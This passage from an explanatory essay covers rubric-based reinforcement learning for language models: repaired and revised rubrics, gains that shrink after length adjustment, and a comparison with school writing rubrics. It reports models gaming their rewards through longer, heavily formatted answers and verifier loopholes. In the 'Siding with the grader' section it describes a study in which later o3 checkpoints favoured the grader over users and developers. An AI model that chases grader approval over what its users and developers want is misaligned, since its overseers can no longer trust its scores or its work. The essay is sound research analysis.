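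The researchers tested the rubrics by checking how often each gave the better of two answers the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt did so 70.1 percent of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1 percent of the time. When a model described possible loopholes without writing the bad answers, the figure was 71.7 percent. The best competing method, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reached 74.0 percent by sharpening the criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones.

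They then trained three small models with each kind of rubric, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these are the percentages of comparisons won on two tests of general chat, before and after a statistical adjustment for length or style:

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
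| None | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Written directly | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| Repaired | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

Sharper criteria for the best answers raised AlpacaEval scores by 12 points, but by only 3 after adjusting for length. On Arena-Hard, the gain fell from about 6 points to 1.5 after adjusting for style, which includes heavy formatting. Repaired rubrics kept more of their gains after adjustment, but still lost more than half of their improvement on AlpacaEval. This is some evidence that rubric training encourages longer and more heavily formatted answers, and that better rubrics reduce the problem. It is also a reason to distrust results for any remedy if they aren't adjusted for length.

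### Revising rubrics during training

Repairing a rubric before training can miss tricks that appear only after a model has trained for a while. *CARE* (2026) therefore argues for changing rubrics as new tricks emerge, either by rewriting a criterion with a loophole or by adding a criterion for a fault the rubric missed. DR Tulu's rubrics also change during training, and in 2025 Rezaei and colleagues proposed finding new criteria by comparing pairs of answers.

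Fan and Yoon report the most detailed results. Their method scores how well an answer satisfies each criterion's requirement, contains the required content and supports it, then counts only the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, a model uses recent answers to rewrite vague criteria. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", which would have caught the evasive answer about checkups. The method keeps a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges and preserves the original meaning. It also gives more weight to criteria that the model being trained often misses. By the end, the method had changed 45.2 percent of 10,448 medical criteria at least once.

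The small Qwen model scored 8.8 on the accuracy criteria of a difficult medical test before training, 10.6 after ordinary rubric training and 13.0 with revised rubrics, but changing the training algorithm to a variant called Dr. GRPO gave 13.3. Across all models and tests, revising the rubric usually scored higher than the alternatives, but often by a point or less, and each result comes from one run.

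Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final, revised rubric. It scored only 9.0, achieving 5 percent of the full method's gain. On a test with dental X-rays, the figure was 21 percent. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, because a criterion that corrects a late mistake may not help a model early in training. That is plausible, but training on the final rubric also did worse than ordinary rubric training with the original one, so the final rubric may not have been very good.

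### Siding with the grader

All of these remedies are meant to make the score a better guide to quality. They would be less reassuring if training also taught models to please the grader for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated this using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

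The study concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show that rubrics cause this. But it suggests that when answers improve after a rubric is repaired, the model may have learned to answer well in general, or only when the context indicates that a grader will reward it. DeMartino's students recognized school as a special case when they said that a five-paragraph essay "is good for school".

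### Classrooms and training runs

The same kind of incentive influenced the Vermont teachers who expected the dice task to score well and the medical models that added safety warnings. In both cases, a rubric listed some of the features of good work, and work that included more of them scored higher. Some of what each rubric encouraged was worth having.

Teachers read the rubric, though, while a policy usually gets only the scores, so it learns whatever the verifier rewards, including what the verifier rewards by mistake. It resembles the teachers who searched scored essays for the unwritten criteria behind the scores. The larger model in the imitation experiment is closer to an ordinary teacher, since it read the rubric and wrote examples for the smaller model, which picked up the worst habit in any of these studies.

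A state also scores every essay of a given type with the same rubric, so one outline works for all of them. Many of the models were trained on separate criteria for each prompt, so a template should have helped them less. Some template-like habits appeared anyway, probably because the rubrics shared general criteria and the verifiers had the same weaknesses. Writing a new rubric for each prompt may therefore not be enough for a state to stop formulaic writing. If every rubric gives points for visible organization, teachers will still be able to drill students in it.

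Schools could not easily adopt these remedies. A state could score a random half of its criteria each year, but a student who supported their reasons carefully in a year when only organization counted could fairly complain. Model developers, by contrast, can accept uneven scores on individual answers as long as the model improves. Revising the criteria every few weeks would be hard on teachers and would defeat the purpose of telling students what counts. A single overall mark would be easier to adopt, since many states already gave one, but Florida's scorers relied on benchmark papers to decide what the mark meant, and teachers can copy those papers too.

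The greatest advantage of experiments with models is that researchers can return to an earlier version. If a stronger judge finds that quality peaked at step 240 of training, developers can use the model from that step. Nobody can return a 12th grader to the point before the outline became a habit, and Leigh was still teaching hers years after she learned it. Schools also lack a stronger judge. A national writing test could partly fill that role, but none is on the federal schedule through 2036.
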